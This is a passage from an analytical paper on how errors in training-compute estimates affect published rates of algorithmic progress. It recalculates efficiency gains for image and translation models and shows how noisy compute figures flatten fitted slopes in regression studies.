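Other choices affect the result more. Stopping AlexNet's training at epoch 62 would reduce the gain to 30-fold and lengthen the halving time to 17 months. The paper gives the period as seven years in one place and six in another, and using six years with the original gain would shorten the halving time to 13 months. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the result also depends on the accuracy the networks have to reach. In their own model of image classifiers, the halving time falls from 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% to 0.7 months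 for 88%.

Hernandez and Brown argued that the target accuracy made little difference, because they found a halving time of 17 months for matching ResNet-50. But they list the gain as 10-fold in four years, which would be a halving time of 14 months. The inputs suggest that the gain is the wrong number. ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs at 3.86 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-b1 matched it after 71 epochs at 0.70 billion:

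(90 × 3.86) / (71 × 0.70) = 7.0

A sevenfold gain in four years does give 17 months.

Growth trends are much less sensitive to errors than individual estimates are, because compute has grown so much. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was based on a 300,000-fold increase, or about 18 doublings. A twofold error in the first or last compute estimate would change the doubling time only to 3.2 or 3.6 months.

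Some errors cancel when trends are combined. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 and concluded that "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. If both calculations overestimate AlexNet's compute, the growth is underestimated and the efficiency gain overestimated by the same factor, so the product stays the same. An error in the largest run of 2018 doesn't cancel, because it affects only the growth figure.

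### The 61-fold gain in translation

Hernandez and Brown's translation result is more fragile than their image result, because it takes both compute figures from earlier estimates. They used 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq and 3.3 × 10^18 for the base Transformer, which reached Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through its run:

4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

The Seq2Seq figure almost certainly covers five networks, and the Transformer figure comes from chip time at close to full speed. Replacing either one changes the result considerably:

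| Seq2Seq estimate | Gain with the Transformer's chip-time estimate | Gain with its operation count |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks, from hardware | 61 | 205 |
| One network, from hardware | 12 | 41 |
| Five networks, from operations | 17 | 56 |
| One network, from operations | 3.3 | 11 |

Over three years, a 205-fold gain means a halving time of less than five months, while a 3.3-fold gain means 21 months. Both of these extremes come from comparing an operation count with a hardware estimate. Using operation counts for both figures gives a 56-fold gain for the ensemble of five networks, close to the published 61-fold gain. The published figure is about right for the ensemble, but only because both of its inputs were too high by a similar factor.

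It is still unclear whether the 20% refers to the score of all five Seq2Seq networks together or to the lower score of one. If it refers to the score of all five, the gain is 56-fold. The gain over one network is then more than 11-fold, because the Transformer would have reached that network's lower score earlier in its run. If the 20% refers to the single network's score, the gain is 11-fold and the halving time is about 10 months instead of six.

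The ninefold gain from GNMT to the big Transformer is also based on chip-time figures. Using the operation count for the Transformer while keeping the chip-time figure for GNMT would make the gain 21-fold.

### How noise flattens a slope

Random errors have a different effect when compute is used to explain something else. In a plot of compute against date, the dates are known, so noise in the compute figures makes the slope less certain but doesn't push it up or down. In a plot of accuracy against compute, the noise spreads the points out horizontally without changing their accuracy. The fitted line becomes flatter, and compute seems to matter less than it does. If the errors are independent of the true values,

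fitted slope = true slope × λ, where λ = 1 − error variance / observed variance

The observed variance is the variance of the logarithm of the compute estimates, including the variation caused by their errors. If the analysis also includes the year, the observed variance is only the variation around the time trend.

This matters for Erdil and Besiroglu's study, which explains the accuracy of image classifiers by their compute, their data and their year of publication. Its halving time for compute requirements is

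ln(2) × compute coefficient / year coefficient

in years. With their coefficients of 0.154 and 0.159, this comes to 8.1 months. Their published average of about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25, comes from repeatedly resampling the data.

Noise in the compute figures shortens this halving time by lowering the compute coefficient and raising the year coefficient. Newer models also used more compute, so the year coefficient picks up part of compute's effect. Algorithms therefore appear to improve faster than they did. The noise also inflates the study's estimate of the share of improvement due to algorithms, which is 25–70% in most cases.

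The size of the effect depends on how much models from the same period vary in compute. Sevilla and colleagues' fit for 2012 to 2022 suggests a standard deviation of about 1.5 orders of magnitude around the trend, if the papers were spread evenly over the period. Image classifiers alone may vary less, so the table also shows results for a standard deviation of 1.0. The table assumes that all estimates have the same grade and that compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, as it did for vision models in Sevilla and colleagues' data.

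| Grade of the estimates | λ if the spread is 1.5 | Corrected halving time (months) | λ if the spread is 1.0 | Corrected halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.96 | 8.8 | 0.92 | 10 |
| Likely | 0.84 | 13 | 0.63 | 59 |
| Speculative | 0.63 | 55 | 0.18 | No progress |

The corrections are approximate because Erdil and Besiroglu's model is not a straight line. Most of their estimates are operation counts for networks with published architectures, so the first row is the most relevant. Its correction lengthens the halving time from 8.1 months to between 8.8 and 10 months, a small change compared with their uncertainty interval. If their estimates had been as uncertain as the one for MedBERT, the study could not have measured the rate of progress with any confidence.

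Some missing information, such as the utilization rate that Erdil and Besiroglu set to 30% by default, doesn't flatten the slope. The true rates vary around their average, but the estimates don't include that variation, so they are less spread out than the true values. This is called Berkson error. It makes the fit less precise, but in a simple linear model it leaves the slope unchanged, provided the true rates are unrelated to the estimates. A misread epoch count or a mistake in a layer formula adds spread to the estimates, which flattens the slope. The table therefore overstates the correction for a dataset in which most of the error comes from standard assumptions.

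Hardware errors matter less for Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models, because it explains performance by the number of parameters and the amount of training data instead of by total compute. Parameter counts are usually reliable, but epoch counts are not. Where the number of epochs was unknown, as it was for many older models, it was assumed to be one. This made nearly all of the affected estimates too low, so the attenuation formula can't correct the error.
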